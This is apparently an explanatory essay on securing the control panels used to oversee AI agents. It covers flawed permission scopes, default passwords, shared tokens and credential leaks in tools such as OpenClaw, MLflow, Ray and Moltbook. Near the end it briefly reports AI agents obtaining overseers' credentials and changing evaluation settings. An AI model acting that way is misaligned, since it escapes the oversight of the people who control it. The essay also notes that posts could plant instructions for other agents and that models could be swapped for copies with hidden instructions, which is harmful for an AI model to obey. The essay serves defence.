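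Kubernetes stores its configuration in a database called etcd, and a program that checks whether etcd is working identifies itself with a certificate. The Kubernetes project warns that certificates used only for these checks typically give full read and write access to the database. Someone who copies one could change the cluster's access rules. Administrators can rarely limit what a valid certificate permits, so they need to guard the certificates closely and restrict which machines can connect to etcd.

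### A request that gains permission on the way

An oversight interface often passes a request through several programs, each of which needs to know what the person is allowed to do. OpenClaw handled these permissions incorrectly in CVE-2026-42429, a vulnerability that let a request with the read scope gain the write scope, which allowed it to send messages and use tools.

The flaw involved plugins, add-ons that can have their own web addresses on OpenClaw's server, the Gateway. Some organizations put a trusted proxy in front of the Gateway that logs people in, forwards their requests and specifies each request's scopes. According to OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' security notice, a plugin could receive write permission even when the proxy had specified only read.

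The harm depended on what the plugin could do. A plugin that only drew a chart would have had little use for the extra permission, but one that could send messages or start tools might have done so for an observer. Checking the scopes it received would not have prevented this, because they included the extra permission.

The correct rule is that a component may narrow a request's permissions but never widen them. If I is the set of scopes that arrives, O is the set passed on, and ↓I is I together with every scope its members include, the rule is

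O ⊆ ↓I.

OpenClaw's read scope includes session read but not write, so the Gateway may pass on read or session read, but not write. Version 2026.4.8 fixed the flaw, and the maintainers added tests to detect it if it returns.

A plugin may need permissions that the person using it lacks, for instance to save its own settings. It should use its own service account for that one task and the person's scopes for everything the person requests. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the plugin can use its extra permissions.

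### A score of 2, 6 or 7.1

The flaw's severity scores vary widely. The maintainers rated it 2.0 out of 10 (Low) in their notice. NVD's *CVE-2026-42429 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a score of 6.0 (Medium) from the security company VulnCheck. NIST, which runs the database, has not scored the flaw itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42429* (2026) lists the same 6.0 and a 7.1 (High) under an older version of the scoring system.

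The 2.0 and 6.0 scores come from the same version of the system, so the difference comes from the scorers' assumptions. The maintainers assumed an attacker needs local access and can do only limited damage to data or settings. VulnCheck assumed an attacker can work over a network and do serious damage, and it also counted a small loss of confidentiality.

The maintainers describe OpenClaw as a local assistant under its user's control and do not assume that it separates people who distrust each other. The low score makes sense for one person with a laptop, because the person with read access is also the owner and could log in with more permissions. The higher score is a better guide for the refund shop, because its 36 observers should not be able to send instructions, let alone a thief with an observer's login.

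It may also be the better guide for most of the installations the flaw affected. An organization that has a proxy declare a read scope presumably wants some requests to be read-only. A severity score is useful for deciding what to repair first, but an organization that depends on separating observers from operators should treat any flaw that breaks that separation as urgent, even if the software's maintainers rate it low.

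### A second route without the check

OpenClaw's allowlist names the accounts that may message an agent. Changing it should require the admin scope, but until version 2026.3.24, a chat command let people with only the write scope change it. This gave operators an administrator's power, and the same kind of mistake could give observers control.

GitLab's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026) traces the flaw to the Gateway's second check, which depends on what a chat command would do. The code for several similar commands required the admin scope at this check, but the code for the allowlist command checked only that the sender was allowed to use commands before saving the change.

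The omission dates from when a developer added the command, and it was present in releases from version 2026.1.20 to 2026.3.23. OpenClaw's version numbers are dates, so this was about two months. GitLab rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10 (Medium), while OSV lists VulnCheck's score of 7.1 (High) under the newer scoring system.

An allowlist controls who can message an OpenClaw agent, and anyone who can message the agent can use its tools through it. If the refund shop used the affected version, a thief with an operator's token could add an outside account to the list. Even if the shop then cancelled the token, the thief might still be able to message the agent from that account. The flaw allowed lasting changes to both the configuration and a separate store of approved accounts. The update adds the missing check but does not remove accounts added earlier, so an administrator also needs to review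 both lists.

GitLab's notice recommended requiring the admin scope for every allowlist command that makes a change. It also recommended testing that a request with the write scope fails and one with the admin scope succeeds, in both places where OpenClaw stores the list. The second test matters because a check that refuses everyone would pass the first, and someone would soon be tempted to remove that check.

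The notice justifies calling this a true security flaw by pointing to the commands that already required admin access. The Kubernetes researcher made much the same argument about consistency, with less success. The argument is good in both cases because a product's other checks are evidence of what its developers meant to protect.

Earlier notices had described the same type of mistake in two other chat commands, one of which changed the general configuration. OSV's *CVE-2026-42433* (2026) then recorded another in the tools that send messages. Before version 2026.4.10, people with write access could use those tools to change saved profile settings for Matrix, a chat network, although that change should also have required admin access.

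Adding the missing check to each command fixes that command, but the next developer can forget to include it in a new one. A more durable design would put the check in the code that saves protected settings, so that the same check runs whether a change to the allowlist comes from the web page, the chat command or the messaging tool. This applies the principle of complete mediation. A forgotten check in a new command would also be less likely to matter, because the command would have no other way to save the change.

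The refund shop's $50 limit needs the same protection. Suppose an administrator can change it on the settings page, in a chat with the agent or by uploading a file. If only the settings page requires a second person's confirmation, a thief will use one of the other two. The shop should therefore require that confirmation for every change to the limit, however it is made.

### A secret that opens another door

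Even when a permission check works correctly, the information it lets an observer read can give them a way to act. If that information includes a working password or key, the observer can log in to another system and do whatever the credential allows. The original system's roles don't limit this, because the other system accepts the credential as valid.

Kubernetes stores passwords, keys and similar data in objects called Secrets. According to its documentation, permission to "list" Secrets reveals the contents of every Secret listed, not just the names, as an administrator might expect. Permission to "watch" Secrets for changes also reveals their contents. Neither permission allows an observer to change a Secret, but either can give the observer an operator's credentials. Monitoring accounts should have neither permission unless they need the secret values for their work.

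Langfuse, an open-source platform that developers use to record and inspect what their AI applications do, had a less obvious leak. A project can store connections to AI providers, each with the provider's web address and a secret key that Langfuse uses to send requests. Langfuse's *Responsible Disclosure*, the company's list of reported flaws, includes one that let people with the ordinary "member" role retrieve those keys.

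According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41487* (2026), a Langfuse member could obtain a connection's key without permission to read it and without the key appearing on any screen. The member could ask Langfuse to update the connection with a different address. Langfuse then kept the old key and included it in a test request to the new address, where the member could collect it.

The member role permits some changes as well as viewing, and a stolen AI provider key does not necessarily let the thief instruct the refund agent. But the thief can use the key to send requests to the provider at the shop's expense, and Langfuse's roles do not restrict those requests. If the shop's account has a spending limit, the requests could use it up and stop the agent. If the key also gives access to stored files or other functions at the provider, the thief gets those too. The score of 5.3 out of 10 (Medium) cannot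 reflect all this, because the damage depends on what each key permits.

The flaw affected every Langfuse version from 3.68.0 until Langfuse fixed it in 3.167.0, after three people had reported it. Updating does not disable a stolen key, so an organization that ran an affected version should replace any provider keys that members could have taken.

Langfuse's list also contains two later flaws with the same mistake. One involved webhooks, which are messages that Langfuse sends to another service. If someone with editing rights changed the destination, Langfuse kept the stored header values, which can include credentials, and could send them to a server that person controlled. The other involved connections to outside file storage, where Langfuse reused the stored secret key after someone changed the address.

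A stored secret should be tied to a particular destination. If someone changes the address, the server should discard the secret and ask for it again, so that changing the address gains nothing for a person who doesn't already know the secret. The server also needs to apply this rule to connection tests, including tests of unsaved changes. Redpanda's separate permission for connection tests is a useful addition, but it would not help if an organization granted that permission widely.

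The shop can limit the damage further by giving each connection its own key, with a low spending limit and only the permissions that connection needs. Someone with a leaked key for summarizing conversations could then run up a small bill, but could not approve a refund or exhaust the agent's budget.

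## Default passwords and missing logins

An attacker usually needs an account, even if only an observer's, to exploit a faulty permission check. A default credential removes that obstacle because it ships with the product and is the same in every copy until someone changes it. It is usually for the administrator's account, since a new installation needs one account that can create all the others. An outsider who knows the password therefore has more access than any observer or operator.

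MLflow is an open-source program for tracking AI experiments and storing the resulting models. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, once a team switches on the login, ordinary users can by default read existing experiments but not change them. Administrators can do anything, even where someone has explicitly set their permission to none. The first time a team switched on the login, MLflow created an administrator account, and as of June 2026 the manual still printed its password. Anyone who logged in with that password had full control, even though the server was enforcing its roles correctly.

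If one of the refund shop's four controlling accounts still has its default password and an attacker can reach the login page, the yearly chance of at least one break-in rises from about 8% to effectively 100%. Hardware keys on the other three accounts don't change this. Requiring a second person to confirm each change would still help, but only if the server applies that rule to administrators too.

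### Ways in without a stolen password

A default password is one of several weaknesses that let outsiders in, and each needs a different repair.

| Weakness | What the server checks | Who can get in | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known default password | Whether the visitor knows a published password | Anyone who can reach the login page and has read the manual | Replace the password |
| Login switched off by default | Nothing | Anyone who can reach the server | Switch on the login |
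| Trust in local requests | Where a request seems to come from | Any program on the trusted machine or network, and anyone who can send requests through one | Require a credential from local programs too |

MLflow has had some form of all three. Its login is off unless the person starting the server turns it on, so many teams' servers let visitors in without logging in, and those teams never had a default password to change.

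The third weakness is harder to notice. Organizations often run a proxy on the same machine as a server, for instance to handle encryption, and the server may then treat all the outside requests the proxy forwards as local. MLflow's AI helper, the Assistant, has a check meant to admit only requests from the server's own machine. Version 3.18.0, released in November 2026, made this check reject forwarded requests, according to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's announcements.

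Turning on a login doesn't protect routes that don't check for one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-419* (2026) describes such a gap in MLflow's system for running jobs. If a team had enabled the system and approved at least one type of job, anyone on the network could submit, read and cancel jobs without credentials, even with the login on.

### What the LENS scan counted

In *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common these openings are. They built LENS, a program that finds language-model services on people's own servers, sends them requests, and works out from the replies what an attacker could do. They collected their data in August 2025 and presented the study at The Web Conference in April 2026.

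LENS searched for 16 platforms on FOFA, a search engine that indexes machines on the internet, and found 71,249 entries. FOFA returned at most 9,999 entries per platform, so the samples for the most popular platforms may not be typical. Removing outdated and duplicate entries left about 24,900 separate live servers to test.

The study counted a server as "accessible" if it gave almost any reply, including a refusal, to at least one request, and as "exploitable" if at least one request returned usable content without a login. The study's headline percentages are shares of quite different groups.

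| Finding | Reported share | Share of what | Share of live servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable without a login, all platforms | 75.0% | The 54.1% of live servers that were accessible | About 41% |
| Ollama: an outsider could replace a model with an altered copy | 97.0% | 417 of 430 accessible Ollama servers | 23% |
| AnythingLLM: web interface open without a login | 20.2% | 48 of 238 accessible AnythingLLM servers | 4.6% |
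| SillyTavern: web interface open without a login | 1.6% | 34 of 2,120 accessible SillyTavern servers | 0.8% |
| Open-WebUI: web interface open without a login | 0.8% | 35 of 4,448 accessible Open-WebUI servers | 0.6% |
| Dify: database accepted the default password | 60.6% | 217 of 358 Dify servers with an exposed database connection | 3.5% |

LENS counted some pages as exploitable that a server may reasonably show to anyone, including documentation and the sign-in page, so the 75% figure does not mean that outsiders could control three-quarters of these services. About 91% of the exploitable servers ran Dify or Open-WebUI, yet LENS found no Dify servers and only 35 Open-WebUI servers whose web interface was open without a login. For most of the servers counted in the 75%, then, LENS shows only that some request worked without a login.

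An earlier survey by Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found that 80% of sampled Ollama servers and 0.5% of Open-WebUI servers responded to requests without a login, compared with 23% and 71% in LENS. Liu and colleagues suggest that their stricter criteria, larger sample and different way of identifying servers may explain the gap. Stricter criteria could explain the lower Ollama figure but not the higher Open-WebUI figure. Differences this large are a good reason not to quote either survey's overall percentage as the rate of insecure AI services.

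Ollama runs language models and accepts instructions from other programs. On nearly every accessible Ollama server, an outsider could replace a model with one of the same name that carried hidden instructions, and its users would have no obvious sign of the change. This is a form of control, and it required no login. Hou and colleagues likewise found that tools meant for local use or development often expose their functions without authentication, while tools meant for production are stricter.

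Liu and colleagues recruited volunteers with computer science degrees to set up six platforms from online tutorials, so that they could study the consequences without damaging strangers' systems. On a volunteer's AnythingLLM server, a visitor without a login could read every conversation and had the owner's administrative powers, including the ability to delete stored documents.

The Dify result concerns the database behind the web interface, which holds user accounts, conversations and stored documents. Anyone who can write to the database can change these without going through Dify's login or roles. The 358 owners had made it reachable from the internet, apparently to manage it remotely, and 217 of them had kept Dify's default password. Liu and colleagues list this as CVE-2025-56157, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, for Dify versions up to 1.5.1.

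LENS completed all of these experiments within two hours, so an unprotected panel could be found even if it is online for only an afternoon.

### Counting exposed OpenClaw panels

The AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, and security companies soon began counting its control panels on the public internet. Censys found about 21,600 at the end of January. Bitsight counted more than 30,000 between late January and early February, and SecurityScorecard reported more than 40,000 later in February. The companies used different methods over different periods, so the rising counts do not measure growth in the number of exposed panels.

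These counts include panels that reject anyone without a token. A scanner can detect that a panel responds, and sometimes which version it runs, but not whether its owner chose a strong password or what the agent behind it can do. One machine may also appear at several addresses, and some panels are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. In LENS, only about a third of the entries in the search index led to a separate live server.

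Liu and colleagues could report 217 default passwords because they tried the password, with approval from their university's ethics board. A company that only looks at panels from outside cannot produce such a figure. Finding out how long a panel stays open requires repeated measurements, like those in *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), rather than a single count.

The counts are still useful to an owner. Attackers can reach any panel that appears in a count, so its login and permission checks have to work.

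### The dispute over MLflow's password

Peter Girnus, a researcher at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, reported MLflow's default administrator password in October 2025. In February, the initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) warned that an attacker could use the password to run code with the administrator's permissions. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-2635.

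Another researcher, Sreejith Gopinath, separately reported the same password in April 2026, along with eight other problems. *The Password Was “password1234”. It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose* (Gopinath, 2026) reproduces the maintainers' reply, in which they wrote, "We don't consider this a remote vulnerability." They argued that an installation was at risk only if its operator had switched on the login and then ignored the documented way to set another password. Because the operator had to act first, they rejected a score of 9.8 that assumed an attacker needs no prior privileges.

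Gopinath answered that this confuses the operator's mistake with a requirement on the attacker. Once the operator has made the mistake, the attacker needs no account.

Gopinath is right about the score, because the disputed part describes the attacker's privileges. The maintainers have a fair point about how many installations are at risk, but that is separate from how much damage an attacker can do to one of them. Their argument also puts the blame on operators who had switched on a login and probably thought they were protected.

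The public records also differ on severity. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-421* (2026) gives a score of 9.8, and OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) gives 7.3. Both scores are for an attack that requires no privileges, but the lower one is based on less damage to the data and the service, which is hard to reconcile with an account that can do anything in MLflow.

### A fix that was not a fix

More seriously, the records cite the wrong fix. Zero Day Initiative points to change 19260 in MLflow's code, which was released in version 3.8.0. MLflow's notes for that version describe the change as a fix for a different flaw, in how the server handles file paths. The manual still listed the default password six months after Zero Day Initiative had reported it to MLflow, and well after version 3.8.0.

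The mistake spread to security scanners. Tenable's *MLflow &lt; 3.8.0 Authentication Bypass (ZDI-26-111)* describes a check that reads the version number an installation reports and does not try the password. It would miss a later version that still used the default password and flag an older one whose owner had replaced it. An organization that upgraded to 3.8.0 on this advice could have marked the problem as fixed while the default password still worked.

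MLflow's maintainers agreed with Gopinath that the server should at least warn people, and version 3.12.0 added a warning at startup. Version 3.16.1, released on September 17, 2026, removed the default password. Releasebot's copy of the announcement lists this as a breaking change and cites the same security notice that GitLab's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) lists for the original flaw. This release appears to have fixed the flaw, almost a year after it was first reported.

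But upgrading may not protect an existing installation. According to MLflow's manual, the server uses the configured administrator password only when it creates the administrator account. An account created before the upgrade probably still has its old password, so its owner should change it by hand.

### Ray's dashboard

Ray is open-source software, developed mainly by the company Anyscale, that spreads AI training and other heavy computation across many machines. Its developers chose to rely on the network instead of a login to restrict access. Ray's dashboard shows the machines, the jobs and their logs, and the server behind it also accepts new jobs, which can contain any code. According to Amazon's documentation, access to the dashboard means both read and write access, so without a login, everyone who can view a Ray cluster can also control it.

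Researchers reported Ray's missing login as a vulnerability (CVE-2023-48022) in 2023. Anyscale disputed the report, arguing that Ray exists to run code that people send it and that it tells owners in the documentation to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo described a campaign, which it called ShadowRay, that had targeted exposed Ray clusters since September 2023. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines and collected passwords and keys for databases and AI services. Oligo noted that some security scanners had not warned about the flaw because its official record marked it as disputed. Disagreement over whether something counts as a vulnerability can thus leave owners uninformed, much as the wrong fix did for MLflow.

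Oligo reported a second campaign in November 2025, in which the attackers used captured clusters to find and attack others. By then Oligo had counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet. That count has the usual limits of a scan, but the campaigns show that attackers do use exposed servers.

Although Anyscale reasonably describes what Ray was built for, its position is a weak defense of the default, because the attacks showed that many owners did not keep Ray inside such a network. Version 2.52, also released in November 2025, added an optional token login but left it switched off. In its basic form, the whole cluster uses one token, so the login keeps outsiders away but doesn't separate observers from operators.

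A trusted network also offers less protection than it seems to. Ray's dashboard normally listens only to its own machine, but a developer's web browser runs on that machine too, and a malicious website can try to make the browser send requests to the dashboard. Ray had a safeguard against browser requests, but in 2026 researchers found that it blocked requests that create or change something and not requests that delete. An attacker could therefore use a website to delete jobs or shut down a running service without connecting directly to the machine. Version 2.54 fixed this. Checking a credential on every request would also have stopped the attack.

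### The industrial precedent

Exposed control panels with known passwords had already led to security failures in factories and waterworks. In November 2023, attackers whom US agencies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The Israeli company Unitronics had made the controller and shipped such devices with a publicly available default password. The attackers put a political message on the controller's screen, and staff switched the pumping station to manual operation. Unitronics later released software that required customers to change the password.

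In December 2024, CISA and the US Environmental Protection Agency warned in a fact sheet that strangers could view and change the operation of water systems through control panels exposed to the internet. Earlier that year, pro-Russian groups had pushed pumps beyond their normal limits, switched off alarms, and changed administrators' passwords to lock out the operators. The agencies' first recommendation was to disconnect the panels from the internet. Where that was impossible, they recommended strong passwords and two-factor authentication.

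For anyone who oversees an AI agent, the most worrying part is that the operators were locked out. Someone who steals the administrator's account can stop everyone else from using the stop button, which is another reason to keep the refund shop's stop page on a separate machine with its own login.

### What each remedy still permits

Makers of these products can deal with default passwords in several ways, and Liu and colleagues recommend most of them. Each leaves something open.

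| Remedy | What it still permits |
|---|---|
| Warning at startup | The server runs with the known password for as long as nobody acts on the warning |
| Forced change at first login | Whoever logs in first chooses the password, and may choose a weak one |
| Random password for each installation | Someone may find the password in a log or a setup file |
| Refusal to start without a safe setting | The owner may switch the login off to get the server running |
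| No network exposure by default | Programs on the same machine can still connect, and so can outsiders once the owner opens the server to colleagues |

A warning is the weakest remedy. MLflow's manual already told administrators to change the password as soon as possible, and a startup message mostly reaches the same people, if anyone reads the server's log. The warning in version 3.12.0 also appears to have depended on the password in the configuration file, not the account's actual password. Administrators who had changed the password in MLflow but not in the file would get a false alarm. Those who edited the file after MLflow had created the account would get no warning, even though the old password still worked.

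A forced password change is much better, provided that the administrator logs in before an attacker does. If the shop installs a dashboard at nine in the morning and the administrator first logs in at two, an attacker has five hours to claim the account. The server can prevent this by requiring a one-time code that it displays only on the machine itself. Weak passwords are another problem, especially in a product like MLflow, whose manual says there is no limit on login attempts. If the administrator picks one of the million most common passwords, a program that makes 100 guesses a second will find it in under three hours. The server should therefore reject common passwords at every change, including the first. Releasebot's notes for MLflow 3.17.0 include a fix for a route that had let people update a password without meeting the password rules.

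Liu and colleagues write that forced setup greatly reduces the use of default credentials, but they give no figures. Still, the reasoning is sound, because default credentials cannot stay in use if the server does not let users keep them.

A random password removes both of those problems. The product generates it during installation, so nobody can look it up, and one copy's password does not open any other copy. The password still has to reach the administrator, and if the server writes it to an ordinary log, every observer who can read logs can become an administrator. The installer should show it once, on the server's own screen, and require the administrator to change it at the first login.

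If a server refuses to start when a security setting is missing, its owner will notice the mistake, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Since version 3.17.0, MLflow has refused to start if the login is on but the owner has not set a secret key that protects against forged requests. But an owner in a hurry can still start the server by turning the login off. MLflow should therefore also refuse connections from other machines while the login is off.

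Keeping a new server off the network protects it during setup, when it is most likely to have an unsafe setting. This is not enough in the long run, as Ray shows, because people install oversight interfaces so that several colleagues can use them, and someone eventually opens the server to the network.

For the refund shop, the best setup is a dashboard that initially accepts connections only from its own machine, creates a random administrator password, and stays closed to the network until login is turned on. At every start, the server should also test whether any account still accepts an old default password. It can do this without storing readable passwords by running the old default through the same check it uses at login. If the password still works, the server should disable that account but leave the stop page running, so that staff can halt the agent while the administrator sets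 a new password.

The shop's database, proxy and job system need the same protection. At 217 of the Dify installations in LENS, a strong password on the web interface would not have kept an intruder out of the database.

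## Shared credentials and self-granted permissions

Replacing a default password keeps strangers out, but a small team may then give the new password to everyone who needs the dashboard. The password becomes a shared credential, one that several people or programs use. Even if all of them are trustworthy, the server cannot tell them apart, so it cannot prevent observers from using the operators' controls.

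### One token for the auditor and the operator

Suppose the refund shop's auditor and shift operator use the same token. They now share a row of the access matrix. If A is the set of rights the auditor needs and B the set the operator needs, that row must contain at least

A ∪ B,

or one of them cannot do the job. The operator needs all of the auditor's rights, plus the rights to resume the agent, approve refunds and send instructions. The auditor therefore gains three powers, and so does anyone who copies the token from the auditor's laptop.

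Sharing a token also undermines the rule that operators may not approve refunds they prompted. The server enforces this rule by comparing names, and operators who share a token appear under the same name, so neither can approve a refund the other prompted. On a busy day, someone will be tempted to turn the rule off.

Suppose someone approves a $900 refund for a customer who never complained. The log contains the shared token, the time and the amount. The auditor and the operator both deny approving the refund, and neither can prove they didn't. The auditor would normally investigate, but is now a suspect. The shop can check the shift rota and the network address, but these may not identify who did it, because both people may work in the same office and a thief may have used either laptop.

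AI agents make it even harder to tell who acted. In *Breaking the Paperclip*, Layani (2026) describes how an agent given a task by a person may call on other agents or tools, with each step possibly using a new credential. The last system in the chain logs only the last credential. Layani recommends recording the original request, the agent's identity, the policy decision, the credential, the tool and the resulting change. Layani's employer, Oasis Security, sells software for managing agents' access, but the advice suits the refund shop. The shop cannot stop people from approving their own refunds unless its log records who prompted each one.

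When the operator leaves the company, the shop has to cancel the shared token to keep them out, which also locks out the auditor and any wall screen or reporting program that uses it. Until someone gives them all a new token, none of them can use the dashboard to stop the agent. The administrator therefore has a good reason to wait for a quiet day, and until then the former employee can approve refunds. With separate tokens, the administrator could cancel the operator's without affecting anyone else.

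### Clients that name their own permissions

A shared password proves only that a visitor knows it. The server must still determine what the visitor may do, and a carelessly designed server grants whatever permissions the visitor's program requests.

A program can reasonably request less than its user is entitled to, as the shop's wall screen does. The danger lies in requests for more. If D is the set of scopes a client declares, and G is the set that the server's own records grant to the verified person or device, the client should receive

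E = ↓D ∩ ↓G,

where the arrow again adds every scope that the listed ones include. Someone whose record grants only the read scope then gains nothing by declaring the admin scope. If the server leaves out G, the client gets whatever it declares.

OpenClaw's Gateway had this flaw in two places. It normally requires someone to approve, or "pair", a new device before granting it any scopes. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), a client with the shared password or token could present an unapproved device and receive any operator scope it requested, including admin. The device provided its own signature, which can show that the same device has returned but not that anyone trusts it. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. Version 2026.2.25 requires pairing for these connections too, apart from some existing exceptions for OpenClaw's own control page.

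OSV's *CVE-2026-35663* (2026) records the other mistake. Before version 2026.3.25, an operator without admin rights could request wider scopes when reconnecting and become an administrator without approval. The February fix evidently left this flaw in place for another month.

OSV lists a severity of 5.3 out of 10 (Medium) for the first flaw and 8.7 (High) for the second, although both could give an administrator's powers to someone who should not have them. Both scores are for an attacker who works over a network and already has some access, but the lower score counts only minor changes to data or settings. It may be lower because OpenClaw already treats anyone with the shared password as a trusted operator. As with OpenClaw's plugin flaw, the higher score is the better guide for the refund shop.

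Both repairs follow from the principle that the server must derive permissions from an identity it has verified. The server checks the credential, identifies the person or device it belongs to, and looks up that party's scopes in its own records before considering what the client requested. It must repeat this at every reconnection, because the client's own record of its permissions is also unverified.

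According to OpenClaw's current documentation, when a known device requests wider scopes, the Gateway creates a pending request, and approvers cannot grant scopes they lack. When someone requests admin access through the control page, the Gateway rechecks that person's role after the approval, in case an administrator demoted them while the request was waiting. It then delivers the new token only to the requesting device.

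The shared password remains an exception. Several of OpenClaw's web connections for other programs give anyone who presents it the full default set of operator scopes, even if the program declares fewer. A shop therefore cannot make a reporting script read-only by giving it the shared password and a read-only label. Honoring the narrower declaration would prevent accidents but not attacks, because a thief could leave it out.

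### Requesters who approve themselves

An approval step adds little if the person requesting a permission can also approve it. Layani found this weakness in Paperclip, an open-source program for running "zero-human companies", in which AI agents carry out assigned work. In the mode meant for signed-in users, Paperclip by default let anyone who could reach the server create an account without an invitation or a verified email address. A new user could then request a lasting credential for a command-line program and approve their own request, which produced a key with what Paperclip calls board-level access.

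Only an administrator of the whole server could create a new company in Paperclip, but anyone with board-level access, which the key provided, could import one from a file, with much the same result. An imported company can contain agents that run commands on the server, so an outsider could go from having no account to running commands with the Paperclip program's permissions. The flaw, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum severity score of 10.0.

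Paperclip had a request and an approval but did not check that they came from different people, so it did not enforce separation of duties. Comparing account names would not have been enough, because anyone could register twice and use one account to approve the other's request. The approver also needs a permission that new accounts do not receive automatically.

Self-approval is harmless in some settings. Many services let people log in on a television by confirming a code on their phone. This shows that one person controls both devices, and it adds no new powers if the television can do only what that person already could. Layani argues that Paperclip's lasting key needed an independent decision. This is the stronger position for an oversight interface, because even a key that permits nothing new keeps working after its owner logs out, and a thief can copy it.

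Paperclip repaired the flaw in version 2026.416.0. Importing a new company now requires a server administrator's rights, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. Registration stayed open, and by Layani's account the repair did not require a second person to approve credentials. A self-approved key is therefore as easy to get as before, though it can do less, and the server's safety still depends on the checks on every other powerful operation. Later changes restrict which kinds of agent people can import and, where required, hold new agents for the company's approval.

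### One permission that covers many agents

Some of those other checks were faulty too. GitLab's *GHSA-3xx2-mqjm-hg9x* (2026) describes a Paperclip user who belonged to one company but could list, create or revoke agents' keys in another. The server checked that the user had a board-level login but not which companies that login covered. A permission has to specify whose agents it applies to as well as what its holder may do with them.

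On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, strangers could reach every agent without logging in. The site's web page included a database key, which every visitor's browser downloaded. The cloud security company Wiz explains in Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* that this is normal for databases hosted by Supabase, the service Moltbook used. The key identifies the database, and separate rules determine which rows each person may read or change. Such a rule might let a user edit a post only if

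author(post) = user.

Moltbook had no per-row access rules, so the key was in effect a shared credential that let anyone on the internet read and write every row.

Wiz found tokens for about 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 people. Reading an agent's token was enough to gain control of it, because anyone with the token could post and send messages as that agent. Someone could also edit any post on the site and insert instructions that other agents might follow.

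Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31, 2026, and Moltbook secured the first tables by 23:29. An hour later, Wiz found that it could still change other users' posts, because the first repairs had not blocked writes to the public tables. Moltbook blocked these edits at 00:44 and secured the last exposed tables by 01:00. Three hours is a fast response, but if a shop repaired its dashboard in the same order, anyone could still change its refund limit for part of that time, even after its messages had been made private.

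Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all the site's code. Wiz suggests that AI coding tools should switch on per-row rules by default. With that fail-safe default, a forgotten rule would have left Moltbook's pages empty, and somebody would have noticed before the launch. Closing the database does not cancel tokens that someone has already copied. A platform in this position has to replace them all, and its users have to replace any outside credentials they exposed, such as the OpenAI keys that some agents had sent each other in private messages.

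Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building customer-service chatbots, let administrators grant someone the right to edit just one agent's playbooks, which set out how the agent handles conversations. But playbooks can contain program code, and Google ran the code for all of a project's agents in one shared environment. The security company Varonis found that one agent's code could alter this environment and so affect the others (*Rogue Agent*, 2026). Someone with permission to edit one agent could read other agents' conversations and make those agents send customers false messages, such as a request to re-enter a password.

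The permission therefore extended in practice to every agent that used the shared environment. Suppose the refund shop ran five such agents, each with two editors of its own. Only two people would be listed as editors of the refund agent, but all ten could tamper with it. At the earlier, made-up risk of 2% per account per year, the chance that a thief gets into at least one account is about 4% for two accounts and about 18% for ten.

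Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. A Google spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), called the problem "fully mitigated" and said that Google knew of no customer compromise and that customers did not need to do anything. According to Varonis, however, both companies recommend that customers check for suspicious playbook changes. The Hacker News (2026) also advises checking which roles and accounts hold the edit permission. The more cautious advice is better because the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none. Google's logs did not record changes to the shared environment, and an attacker could restore the original playbook afterward.

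Other flaws in Dialogflow let people reach beyond the agent they were allowed to edit. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes how developers could use the platform's access token to gain powers over a whole project, until Google fixed the flaw in February 2025. Tenable found that some tools ran under a service account with broad permissions, so anyone who could edit a tool could use cloud services they had no permission to use directly. In March 2026, Google added a missing check on playbook imports. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) rates that flaw 9.4 out of 10 because it could lead to the takeover of a project. To find out what an edit permission allows, an administrator has to check the accounts and machines the agents use as well as the permission list.

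### Keeping overseers' credentials away from the agent

A monitored agent should never share a credential with the people who oversee it. Suppose a developer lets the refund agent use the shift operator's token to look up the refund limit. The agent can now approve its own refunds, and those approvals appear in the log under the operator's name. If the agent misbehaves and the shop cancels the shared token, the operator loses access to the dashboard during the emergency.

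The threats modeled by Ditz, Lazar and colleagues include an AI agent that obtains an overseer's credentials. In 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained some of the company's internal keys and credentials, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In July of that year, the agents changed evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

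Issuing two tokens is not enough to keep them separate. An agent that can read files on the operator's laptop may find the operator's session token there, and an agent that works through the operator's web browser is already logged in as the operator. The refund agent should therefore run on a machine that no overseer uses, and operators should never paste a password into a conversation with it. Each approval should also require the operator to touch a hardware key, which the agent cannot do.

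Azure SRE Agent breaks this separation by design when it borrows a person's credentials for a task. An Administrator has to approve this, which makes it much safer than a standing shared token. Giving the agent's own account the extra permission for that task would be better still. The log would then show that the agent acted, and the customer could revoke the agent's access without affecting the person's.

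### What the repairs cost

The shop can undo most of this sharing, but each remedy takes work and some create new ways to lose access.

| Remedy | What the shop gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An account for each person | Different rights, a name in the log, and a way to remove one person | Someone has to open 40 accounts and close each one when its owner leaves |
| A service account for each program | The same benefits for programs | More credentials to store, replace and assign to an owner |
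| Short-lived tokens | A stolen or forgotten token soon stops working | Everyone depends on the service that issues them |
| A second approver | Nobody can grant themselves a permission | Delay, and the approver's time |
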